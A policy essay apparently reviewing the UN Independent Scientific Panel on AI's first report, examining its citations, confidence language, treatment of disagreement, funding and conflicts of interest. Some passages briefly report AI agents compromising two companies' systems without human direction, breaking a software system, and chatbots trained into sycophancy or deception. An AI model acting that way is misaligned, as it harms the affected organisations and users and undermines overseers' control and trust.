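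Bengio addressed the UN Security Council the same week. He said that AI companies admit catastrophic risks, and he called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies such as licensing, so he was giving his own opinion. Governments could easily mistake it for the Panel's because he is its Co-Chair.

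The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments there to establish independent oversight and to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, which is close to the Panel's purpose, although the article doesn't mention the Panel. His deadline would fall during the same General Assembly session as the review of the Compact, so governments could consider both together. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and his successor may have other priorities.

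The summit also issued a Call to Action, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. The Panel's second brief, published the day before the summit, covered the same subject and identified data as the area where investment was scarcest. Participants, however, proposed regional pools of AI chips. These could still be worthwhile, since the Panel also considers suitable computing power necessary. The brief probably came out too late for delegates to change their proposals in response.

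### Is once a year often enough?

Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the report's figures "run through May", which she said already felt like a while ago in this field. The evidence on cyberattacks shows how quickly a report can become outdated. The Panel relied mainly on Mozilla's use of AI to find security bugs and on a laboratory benchmark of known software weaknesses.

The OpenAI incident began in May, while the members were still finishing the report, and ended in July, the month they published it. They published their assessment of the incident in September. Until then, an official who relied on the Panel would have known that models can find and reproduce software flaws and that criminals had used AI to assist in cyberattacks, but not that agents had compromised two companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps.

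The Panel's general warning that safeguards are falling behind has held up better than its details, and the incident is further evidence for it. The warning is enough to decide that hospitals need better network security, but not how much to spend or how soon. The figures in the first report will be about a year old when the next one appears in May 2027. At the rates the Panel gives, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have grown between three and eight times by then.

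A yearly report is frequent enough for many other subjects, where a quarterly one would mostly repeat the last. The number of languages that AI serves badly and NVIDIA's share of the chip market probably won't change much in six months, and studies of AI and jobs take a year or two.

Thematic briefs can fill part of the gap. The members published the September brief about two months after the incident ended. At that pace, a brief on an incident that ended in December 2026 could reach governments in February 2027, three months before the next report. The Panel could also keep a short table of capability figures up to date on its website, which would take much less work than a new brief.

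Publishing briefs quickly has drawbacks, though. The members are unpaid, so each brief takes time from the annual report, and a fast schedule leaves less time to find mistakes. The Panel also relies on companies and outside testers such as METR to run tests and publish the results, and it cannot make them do so. Briefs, unlike the annual report, have no guaranteed place on the agenda of the Global Dialogue. The Panel has so far released them just before or during large meetings, when officials were already thinking about AI, and a brief released at a quieter time could easily go unread.

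## How rigorous is the first report?

A rigorous scientific assessment lets readers trace its claims to evidence, explains how that evidence was weighed, states how confident its conclusions are, shows where experts disagree and identifies what nobody yet knows. The Panel is candid about many gaps in the research, and most figures in its preliminary report have a numbered source. But some of those sources don't support the claims attached to them, and the report doesn't state a method for weighing evidence, use a confidence scale or record disagreements among the Panel's members.

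### Four claims checked against their sources

The Panel writes twice that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, citing a study of Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, both times. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026, but they included only those that software had already classified as being about health and fitness. Their sample therefore can't be used to calculate what share of all conversations concerns health. They found that nearly one in five of these health conversations involved personal symptoms or conditions. "One in four" does not appear in their preprint. The Panel cites the version they published in *Nature Health* in April, whose abstract describes the same sample.

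The figure could still be roughly right. An earlier study of Copilot by the same team found that health was the most common topic on mobile phones, and the Panel may have confused the two studies. People clearly do consult chatbots about their symptoms, which is the Panel's wider point. However, the Panel writes "reportedly" when it first gives the figure but omits the word when it later uses the figure to argue for guardrails.

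The claim about persuasion is better supported. The Panel says that post-training (further training after a model has learned from large amounts of text) can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure from experiments in which almost 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with AI models. However, the figure is a best case, and probably refers to a small open model whose effect on opinions rose from about six to nine points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers applied the same technique to commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points.

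The Panel wrongly says that prompting, the instructions given to a model, can add "a further 27%". The 27% comes from a separate result, that models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, while models told only to be persuasive moved them by 8.3. A reader who combined the two percentages would conclude that a model can become almost twice as persuasive (1.51 × 1.27 = 1.92), which the study did not find. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would be 69% more persuasive than the average condition they tested.

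The Panel also says that developers can fine-tune small open models to match the persuasiveness of frontier models, so that "virtually anyone" could use AI to influence people at scale. In the study, fine-tuning a model on successful conversations made no significant difference to its persuasiveness. The researchers succeeded by training a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. A well-organised campaign could do this cheaply, but "virtually anyone" is too strong.

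The third claim is that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The Panel's source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the figure is for Google alone. Meta was only aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The claim may well be true of other leading developers, but the blog post doesn't show it. The Panel also leaves out that engineers had approved the code, which Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) includes. The omission matters because the Panel uses the figure in its warning about AI that speeds up its own development, and review by engineers is an imperfect check on that process.

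The last claim is about new kinds of work. In its section on the economy, the Panel says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The year 1940 is almost certainly right, because the title of the cited article gives the period as 1940–2018. In the executive summary, the Panel changes 1940 to 1945 and "roughly" to "over", and omits the United States. The wrong date is harmless, but the omission could lead an official in Kenya to think the figure describes jobs worldwide.

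Outside reviewers would probably have caught most of these errors. The four figures are conspicuous ones rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the report's other claims are wrong.

### Missing and misplaced citations

Some claims in the report have no citation. The Panel gives no source for the finding that chatbots responded harmfully in 9% of interactions, the 83.1% success rate on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, or the evidence from 12 countries on early food aid. The likely source for the food aid evidence, a review by the World Food Programme, is in the reference list. The Panel also cites nothing in the paragraph where it warns of a growing risk of losing control over AI agents. It cites relevant experiments elsewhere, but a government official who wants to check this warning, the most alarming claim in the report, has to search for them.

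Other citations lead to works that have little to do with the claim. The table gives five examples, judged by the titles and dates in the reference list.

| Claim in the report | Work cited |
|---|---|
| Measures of AI capacity overlook human skills and supportive institutions | The European Convention on Human Rights, from 1950 |
| Synthetic media make it harder to recognise authentic content | A paper on how coding models memorise training data |
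| AI tools help pupils when teachers are well prepared | A 2017 study of the One Laptop per Child programme |
| Task-specific AI is easier to govern than general-purpose AI | A 2019 review of the politics of digital farming technology |
| Task-specific AI for diagnosis fits within existing regulation | A trial of AI meant to improve clinicians' well-being, and a comparison of language models with clinicians |

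The example about task-specific AI matters most because the claim is central to what the Panel says about health. The claim is plausible, but a 2019 review cannot have compared farming software with chatbots that did not yet exist.

The most likely explanation is clerical. Seven working groups wrote in parallel for a few months, and someone then had to merge their references into one list. Governments may quote the report for years, so a person should still check every citation against its source, which would take one careful reader a few weeks at most.

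### What is in the 386 references?

The table counts several kinds of entry in the United Nations publication's reference list. The categories overlap.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeats of an earlier entry | 44 |
| Documents published by AI developers | 21 |
| Research papers by developers' staff | About 12 |
| Entries with a Panel member among the listed authors | At least 17 |
| News agency and newspaper reports | 6 |
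| *International AI Safety Report* and its updates | 3 |

Without the repeats, the list has about 340 works. Repeats can make evidence look broader than it is. For example, the Panel's discussion of sycophantic chatbots cites entries 130 and 131, which are the same article in *Science*.

News reports are a small part of the list, even counting the few articles from magazines and the UN's own news service. The Panel mostly cites them for events, such as a lawsuit or an election incident, for which a news agency is a reasonable source.

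The Panel lists the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* twice, as entries 10 and 21, and a 2025 update as entry 229. It cites the three entries eight times in total, a small share of all its citations, but several of the eight appear at important points: the evidence dilemma, the complaint that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill, and the judgment that current governance instruments are insufficient. Bengio chaired that project as well, so these citations give the Panel's conclusions little independent support. They also point readers to another summary of research instead of the original studies.

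The Panel's members also cite their own research. Together, nine of them wrote or co-wrote at least 17 entries in the reference list. The estimate that more than 1,000 unserved languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems comes from a preprint that Panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote. The Kenyan evidence on AI support for health workers comes from a preprint by another member, Bilal Mateen, and his colleagues. Leading experts can hardly avoid citing themselves, and IPCC authors do it too, but the IPCC has outside reviewers who can object if an author gives their own work too much weight.

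### Does the Panel rely on the companies it criticises?

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of inconsistency because it warns that developers test their own models, yet its claims about capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. They also object that the Panel doesn't say how it corrects for the problem.

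Their examples, METR and Epoch AI, are research organisations that don't sell AI models. METR estimates the doubling time, and Epoch AI compiles many of the benchmark scores. "Developer-adjacent" better describes Scale AI, which publishes the scores for Humanity's Last Exam and supplies data to AI companies. The reference list includes 21 of developers' own documents, about 5% of the total, and 12 of them are cited only to identify open models such as Llama and Qwen.

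The criticism is much more convincing for cybersecurity. The Panel describes how an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. It also reports that a model turned known flaws in Linux into a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer. The only source it cites for these results in that passage is Anthropic's own announcement. Mozilla's count of repaired bugs comes from outside Anthropic, but Mozilla was using Anthropic's model.

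One possible defence of using evidence from developers is that little other evidence exists. Only Anthropic could have described most of the espionage campaign that used its models, and only Google knows how much of its code AI writes. If the Panel had excluded everything from developers, it would have had to leave out some of the year's most important events.

This justifies using developers' evidence, but not presenting it like any other evidence. Outsiders can check some of it more easily than the rest. OpenBSD's maintainers can confirm whether a flaw is real, but nobody outside Google can verify the 75%. A company's motives also vary from case to case. A developer that reports something dangerous about its own model could hurt its business, which would make the report more believable. But the report may also help the company, because Salvaggio argues that warnings about AI's terrifying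 power work as free advertising.

The Panel could fix most of this by saying in the text who produced each figure. For example, it could have written, "Google says that AI writes 75% of its new code, which its engineers then approve." That is barely longer than the Panel's sentence and would have prevented two of its mistakes.

### Method and confidence

The Panel promises a balanced analysis but doesn't explain how its members searched for studies, which ones they excluded or how they weighed a randomised trial against a survey. Dozens of the report's references are preprints, which other scientists may not yet have reviewed, and the text doesn't distinguish them from journal articles. A trial of AI in breast cancer screening and a magazine article about a Russian health assistant look equally reliable unless the reader checks the reference list.

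The report also has no fixed terms for how confident the Panel is in a claim. It uses ordinary words such as "may", "potentially" and "reportedly", so readers have to guess how much doubt each one expresses.

The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. It combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. When it can estimate a probability, it also uses defined terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

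These terms would change one important sentence in the executive summary. The Panel writes there that AI makes it easier to produce and target persuasive content, "contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity". In IPCC style, the sentence might become two:

- AI makes it easier to produce and target persuasive content (robust evidence, high agreement; high confidence).
- This content is gradually weakening people's ability to agree on facts (limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence).

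These ratings are illustrative, and the members might choose others. But the Panel admits that these effects on society are poorly understood, so it could hardly claim high confidence in the second statement. A minister who read both statements could prepare for cheap propaganda immediately and pay for research on its long-term effects.

Giving confidence ratings to the few dozen main findings would probably help readers enough to justify the extra work, despite some drawbacks. Forty people would have to agree on each rating, and many ratings would be low because the field is so young. Some governments might then misread "low confidence" as "unlikely", when it means only that the evidence is weak. Ratings would also not have prevented the mistake about Copilot, because a sound rating depends on reading the source correctly.

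### Disagreement behind the consensus

The disclaimer at the front of the report qualifies the members' "broad consensus" by saying that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It also calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Tucker and colleagues think this wording obscures the disagreements that the Panel is supposed to record. A reader learns that some members reject some points, but not which points, how many members reject them or why. Tucker and colleagues expect experts from different fields and regions to disagree, and think much of the value of such a panel comes from showing governments where they do.

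The criticism is right about disagreement among the members but less so about disagreement in published research. For example, the Panel reports economic forecasts that differ tenfold and names the assumptions behind them. It also notes that the forecasters in one large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, not whether AI will advance. In its account of Romania's annulled election, the Panel reports that the platform disputed the findings and that experts differ on AI's role.

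The report's treatment of AI's future is much weaker. The Panel lists larger models and early agents in the short term, networks of agents in the medium term, and self-improving agents with "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. It calls these "possible" trajectories in the heading, but gives only one sequence, with no dates or probabilities. Elsewhere, it says that the field is moving "ultimately" towards self-improving systems. It mentions that shortages of energy and good data could slow progress. Bengio acknowledged at the launch that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, but the report leaves this out. The Panel should have included this disagreement, because a government that expects a plateau will prepare very differently from one that expects machines to improve themselves.

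The Panel could say that most members expect rapid progress to continue while a minority doubts it, and give each side's best evidence. It would not have to reveal how individual members voted.

### Does the definition of AI leave out its makers?

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this definition leaves out the people who build AI, continuing a trend in official definitions since 2019. The table compares the four definitions he quotes.

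| Definition | The system's objectives | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU interrupted this trend by restoring the reference to design that the OECD had removed, but the Panel's version is the only one of the four that mentions neither objectives nor design. It also describes modern systems as learning from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this makes the data sound like something a machine has lived through, when people wrote the texts and companies collected them, often against the writers' wishes.

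He calls the result "the system from nowhere", and worries less about the definition itself than about the habits of thought it encourages. For instance, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations. In his account, companies trained models on people's ratings of their answers, this training rewarded flattery, and executives released the models because they profit when users stay. A regulator who thinks in these terms can ask about training data, reward systems and product design. Countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the Panel's framing, so its choice of words could affect their laws.

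However, the Panel holds people responsible in many other passages. Salvaggio quotes one, which says that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", but he treats it as a fleeting exception. The Panel also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and points out that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and model releases. It wants legal incentives for companies to build safer systems, and it says that teaching people about AI must not replace developers' responsibility. Tucker and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, count among the report's "real strengths" the Panel's view that AI's outcomes depend on human and institutional choices.

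The word "erases" in Salvaggio's title is therefore too strong. A definition also doesn't have to name the people responsible. A law can define a car without mentioning its manufacturer and still make the manufacturer pay for faulty brakes. The EU's definition needs more care than the Panel's because it helps determine which products the AI Act covers, while the Panel's has no legal force.

Salvaggio also distinguishes too sharply between the two when he says the Panel mistakes "engineered behavior for emergent behavior", because a behaviour can be both. Developers create the conditions in which a model learns to deceive, but they may neither want the deception nor know about it until someone tests the model. The Panel needs a way to describe behaviour that nobody asked for, and the developer can still be liable for such behaviour.

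His criticism of particular sentences is more persuasive. "Companies trained chatbots in ways that reward flattery" would be more accurate than the Panel's version, and a government reading it would know whom to question. The Panel could add to its definition that people design and train these systems.

### What the Panel says it cannot yet conclude

In its last chapter, the Panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions:

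- whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI increases the danger of chemical or biological attacks by non-state actors, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses, and how much waste and greenhouse gas it produces
- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
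- whether governance instruments work in practice
- how AI affects culture, personal autonomy and social cohesion over time

In one of the best parts of the report, the Panel admits what it doesn't know in several areas and explains what evidence is missing. On productivity, researchers are better at measuring how much AI reduces the cost of existing tasks than at measuring the value of new products. On social cohesion, they have isolated case studies and usage figures but have not followed the same effects for long enough to see them accumulate.

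The list doesn't include how likely people are to lose control of AI agents or how fast AI will progress. Both subjects are central to the Panel's main warning, so readers especially need to know how much about them is uncertain. The Panel does say elsewhere that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, but governments can't judge from that how great the danger is.

The Panel is also inconsistent about governance. It says that evidence on whether governance instruments work is "thin", but it calls the current ones "insufficient" and says elsewhere that most of the necessary instruments already exist. These statements are compatible if the instruments are sound but governments apply them badly, though the Panel doesn't show this.

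Tucker and colleagues would have preferred the Panel to build on rules already in force, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on algorithms and generative AI. They fear that governments will resort to improvised interventions if they consider existing rules useless. The Panel does some of what they want by citing an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for assessing AI's effects on human rights. More such reviews would help governments choose between instruments without the Panel having to recommend one.

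Governments could fill some of the gaps. The Panel warns that AI's economic effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their official statistics and developers give statisticians more data. A statistical office could start by adding a few questions about AI to its regular surveys of companies and workers. If several countries asked the same questions, the Panel could compare the results in a later report.

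## How independent is the Panel of governments, companies and the UN?

The Panel doesn't need approval from governments or the UN for what it writes, so its members have more control over their text than IPCC authors do. In other respects the Panel is less independent. Governments appoint the members and help pay for their work, several members draw a salary from companies whose products the Panel assesses, and a UN office with its own policy agenda coordinates the staff. Outsiders can't judge how much these ties matter, because the UN has not published members' interests or how much donors gave.

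### What can governments influence?

It is fairly clear that governments cannot filter the Panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries. In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly gave them no right to approve or amend reports, and the members state in the preliminary report that they had "full discretion" over its content. Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether governments could filter the text, or whether the Panel even set its own agenda.

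Governments have more control over the agenda. They set the Panel's subject, excluded military AI and tied the annual report to the date of the Global Dialogue. Within those limits, the members choose what to cover, but the deadline can leave them too little time to check their findings.

All 40 members are "experts on mission", a status the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. According to the preliminary report, published by the United Nations, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties "from any Government or other source". UN regulations on the conduct and accountability of such experts also apply to them.

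The promise would clearly require a member to refuse if a ministry told her to remove a sentence about facial recognition. But governments can often influence people without giving instructions. A professor at a state university may know which sentences her government would dislike. Some members have official roles at home, which was part of Ukraine's objection to the Russian member. When Song Haitao presented the Panel's work in Geneva, he praised his own government's policy on capacity-building. He may have meant it, and nothing suggests that anyone told him to say it.

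A single member under outside pressure could not block the report, but could argue for softening a sentence. The member might succeed if the others cared less about that sentence, and readers would not find out.

Governments also decide whether the Panel continues. The founding resolution doesn't rule out second terms, so members who want one have a reason not to annoy too many governments. However, the members are unpaid and nearly all have other careers, so losing the seat would do them little harm. They also haven't avoided subjects that embarrass governments. Their reference list includes a 2026 article in *Nature* on how state control of the media influences language models, and a source on wrongful arrests by American police.

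Some influence from governments may be useful. Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, but that complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The Panel's arrangement seems a reasonable compromise, because governments can tell the Co-Chairs up to twice a year what they want to know but can't change the Panel's answers.

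### The duty to disclose interests

The safeguard against company influence is weaker. It requires candidates and members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. These would presumably include shares in NVIDIA, consulting work for Meta or a spouse's job at OpenAI.

In its FAQ, the Panel says that this disclosure duty and members' service in a personal capacity will keep it independent. But disclosure helps only if somebody uses the information, for instance a reader who trusts a passage less or a committee that asks a member not to draft it. Members' declarations are not public, so readers can't use them. The secretariat may review them privately, but the UN has not described any such review.

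The United Nations publishes a short biography of each member, which usually gives the member's main employer and sometimes a company the member founded. The biographies do not systematically list shares, research grants or consulting fees.

### Should company employees sit on the Panel?

Oweke considers it "questionable" whether the Panel can be protected from undue industry influence when four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. He adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. If the accusations are true, an employee who could not publish an unwelcome finding at work might also hesitate to support it on the Panel. Oweke does not claim that any of the four has done this.

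The best argument for including company employees is that companies build most of the leading models, and their staff know things that outsiders don't. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. People in these jobs can often tell that a benchmark result is misleading or that a proposed safety test would be impractical. Their jobs also give them a stake in what the Panel concludes about regulation and testing.

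Their inside knowledge is also of limited use to the Panel. The Panel may only assess existing research, so Nickel can't use an unpublished Meta experiment as evidence, and his contract probably forbids him to describe it. He can give colleagues valuable help interpreting published research, but the Panel could get much of the same help by consulting company scientists informally, as the founding resolution allows.

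A UN official told reporters that the Panel would have two-way contact with private laboratories, with safeguards against conflicts of interest "as the modalities resolution requires", according to Citizen Portal's summary of the briefing. But the resolution has no rules for meetings between the Panel and a laboratory.

Other designs keep company employees further from the final text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Industry and civil society would have had separate advisory councils, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. Across the Panel's seven working groups, that would allow 21 such people, three times the number of company employees who are members now, but none of them would sit on the committee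 in charge.

The European Union has stricter rules for its own scientific panel on AI. The European Commission (2025) excludes people who are not independent of AI providers and requires the panel's experts to declare their interests publicly on a standard form. Experts must declare anything that people might reasonably see as compromising, including the circumstances of close family members, and update their declarations whenever something changes.

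The EU has a stronger reason than the UN to be strict about conflicts of interest because its experts support the enforcement of the AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the experts were not objectively impartial. The UN Panel makes no decisions that a company could challenge, but it would lose credibility if a conflict of interest came to light.

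ICCL also argued that AI companies have spent heavily for years on think tanks and academic research to influence regulators indirectly. If this is right, excluding company employees would solve only part of the problem. Nickel's job at Meta is public, so readers can take it into account, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the Panel's 28 academics has a laboratory that depends on a company's grants or free computing power. Publishing the academics' research funding would therefore tell readers more than removing the four employees would.

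The EU also pays its experts for their work, while the UN does not. When members spend working hours on the Panel, their employers in effect donate that time. Most members work for universities and seven work for companies, but none of these employers appears on the Panel's list of donors.

### Do the Panel's publications favour companies?

The preliminary report praises the accuracy of the health assistant built on a Sberbank model without mentioning that a Panel member works for the bank. There is no evidence that he suggested the example, and a colleague or the drafting staff may have found it. But a short note would have let readers decide for themselves whether the connection mattered, and a rule on such cases might have prompted someone to look for a better source.

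On the whole, the report is unflattering to the industry. The members criticise companies for testing their own products and describe how few firms control chips and models. Even McNeil, who thinks the UN's plans would strengthen those firms, agrees with the Panel that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them.

Tucker and colleagues see a subtler bias in the first thematic brief. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a software system that the agents overloaded or broke), because these make the model look responsible instead of the company that trained and deployed it. They also think that startling stories about an agent's behaviour help to advertise the agent. The Panel's members anticipated part of this objection in a note on terminology, which says that what they call an agent's goals follow from "deliberate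 corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The note appears near the start and doesn't fully correct dozens of later sentences, but a body that wanted to protect OpenAI would be unlikely to include it.

A report's content is a poor test of the Panel's independence, because a harsh report could serve one company by damaging its competitor, and a mild one could be accurate. To tell whether interests affected the text, readers would need to know what those interests were and who wrote each part.

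### Who pays for the Panel?

In the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions". The fund is a philanthropic organisation created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. No AI company is among the donors it names. The secretariat adds that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these donors.

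The report does not state how much each donor gave, how much of it was in kind or whether any donor attached conditions, and the UN does not appear to have published this elsewhere. Contributions are meant to be public under the founding resolution. The more natural reading is that this includes their size, though a list of donors' names could arguably satisfy it.

The amounts matter because the Panel has so little other money. Based on the published list, the Panel could depend mostly on one private fund (if, for example, Omidyar gave €2 million and Spain gave €50,000) or mostly on one government (if those figures were reversed).

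Conditions matter even more, since a donor could use them to influence which topics the Panel covers. For example, it might offer to pay for a brief on AI in schools but not for one on surveillance. Even if the members wrote the whole brief themselves, the donor would have helped to choose its subject. Nothing suggests that any of the four donors did this. Spain's support is the only contribution that outsiders can connect to a specific activity, the April meeting in Madrid, and paying for a meeting room gives a donor little influence over the Panel's work.

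Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The arrangement is awkward, but there may not have been a better option, since poorer governments have less to give and the UN is short of cash. All three donor countries have nationals on the Panel, but 34 other countries do too, which makes this weak evidence of favouritism.

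Disclosure takes little effort, as the critics' own article shows. Below it, they report that their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and the editors of *Tech Policy Press* add that the publication has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither statement gives amounts, but from these few lines a reader learns that both the Panel and the outlet criticising it have had support from the same philanthropist.

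### The *Byline Times* investigation

The most serious public allegation about the Panel's independence came on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel released its first brief. The British newspaper *Byline Times* reported that its own investigation had found close ties between the Panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

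The allegation concerns people who funded the companies, not the companies themselves, but a tie to a funder can still be a conflict of interest. For example, a member whose research institute receives a grant from an investor in Anthropic might worry about losing it if the Panel recorded a finding that hurt Anthropic's value. The worry would be much weaker if the funder had made a donation years ago and had no remaining financial stake.

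A document proving such a grant would show that the member had an interest to declare, but not that the grant changed the report. Showing that would take further evidence, such as a draft that became milder after the member commented on it, or a subject that the Panel dropped at a funder's request. The distinction matters because the word "ties" covers both an old donation and a current salary.

The UN's reported admission is also ambiguous, because the headline quotes only the word "conflicts". UN officials may have conceded that particular members have conflicts of interest, or they may have said only that members had declared some and that the UN was managing them. The second statement would be far less damaging, since it describes what one would expect from a working disclosure system.

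The Panel openly criticised security lapses in the OpenAI incident, which is some evidence against a simple version of the allegation, that the funders' friends protect the companies. But interests could also push members towards alarm. Someone whose institute receives grants for research on dangerous AI has a professional reason to emphasise the danger, even if they would hold the same view without the money. Salvaggio argues that such warnings also help the companies.

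If members' declarations had been public from the start, the newspaper would have had much less to expose. The UN could still publish the declarations, so that other journalists could check the newspaper's findings and the people involved could respond.

### Is the Panel independent of the UN?

The Panel's formal protections from UN influence are fairly good. UN employees can't be members, and the Panel says UN officials don't direct its scientific work or approve its findings. UN News, the UN's own news service, calls the Panel "fully independent", but it isn't an outside source.

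The main objection is that the Digital Office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, also has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues want the office clearly separated from the scientific work. According to Oweke, governments had foreseen this problem, because UN bodies that compete for mandates also give advice in which they interpret the rules in their own favor. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, without advising on the Panel's procedures or the content of its reports.

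The secretariat's actual role is somewhat broader. The Panel describes it as "logistical, administrative, and other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The members can decline this support, which is an important protection. But unpaid experts with less than four months to write a report will probably accept most of the help officials offer.

The Digital Office also helped to review the candidates, raises money for the Panel and handles the press. None of this is improper, and a small UN body has to get these services from someone. But together they make the Panel quite dependent on one office that has an interest in a larger UN role in AI. If the members found good evidence that global funds for technology rarely help poor countries, for example, it would embarrass UN officials who are promoting a Global Fund on AI. Those officials could not delete the finding, but they could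 suggest that it needed more work, or leave it out of the press release.

The Panel's statement about direction and approval doesn't rule out this milder kind of influence. There is no evidence that it has occurred, and the Panel's half-sentence on the fund does little to promote it.

### How do other bodies handle experts' interests?

Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IPCC. The table also includes the EU's scientific panel on AI.

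| Body | How it handles experts' interests | What the experts' work is for |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Publishes individual declarations in a searchable database | Deciding which medicines companies may sell |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Makes declarations public; excludes people who are not independent of AI providers | Supporting enforcement of the AI Act |
| WHO | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Health advice and guidelines |
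| IPCC | Keeps individual disclosures confidential; a standing committee reviews them | Summarising climate research |
| The UN Panel | Requires disclosure; has published no declarations and described no review | Summarising AI research |

The IPCC, the body closest to the Panel in function, is a respected scientific body that keeps declarations confidential. But an IPCC committee reads the declarations, and outside reviewers check the IPCC's drafts. As far as the public knows, the UN Panel has neither such a committee nor outside reviewers.

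Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should follow the EMA's approach because of the risks the Panel itself describes, above all the concentration of AI in a few companies. The Panel's first thematic brief strengthens their argument. An IPCC report on rising sea levels rarely concerns one company, but the brief assesses an incident at OpenAI. An expert who judges a particular company's conduct is more like an EMA expert evaluating that company's medicine than an IPCC author.

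Publishing everything members disclosed could discourage some good candidates from applying next time. Members may not have expected the public to read their information, and details about relatives or health may deserve to stay private. A short public form could avoid most of these problems by listing employers, significant shareholdings, research funders and paid advisory work from the past few years, while the secretariat keeps the rest confidential.

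### Would the proposed reforms help?

In their July article, Tucker and colleagues propose five reforms:

1. Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and responses to experts' comments.
3. Show disagreements in the text and use calibrated terms for confidence.
4. Publish members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions, with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside.
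5. Pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and separate its scientific work from the secretariat.

They say the missing information is "not evidence of capture", and argue only that the Panel should be able to demonstrate its independence. Dignum served on the Advisory Body, and their laboratory, the AI Policy Lab, sent the UN its views on the terms of reference in its *Submission to the United Nations* (2025). This involvement gives them relevant experience, but people who helped to design an institution may also be disappointed when governments build it differently.

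Publishing the Panel's method would help outsiders see whether members treated a company's evidence like anyone else's. Reporting how many members disagreed with a finding would help too, and would be safer than naming them. If the Panel named the members who accepted or rejected a finding on state surveillance, some could face trouble at home, so the extra transparency could make them less independent of their governments.

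The reform of interests and funding would probably do the most good. Tucker and colleagues assign it to governments and the UN Secretariat, but much of it doesn't need to wait for them. Each of the 40 members could publish a declaration of interests now, and each donor could announce what it gave. The members could also agree that none of them will draft a passage about an employer, funder or product in which they have a stake.

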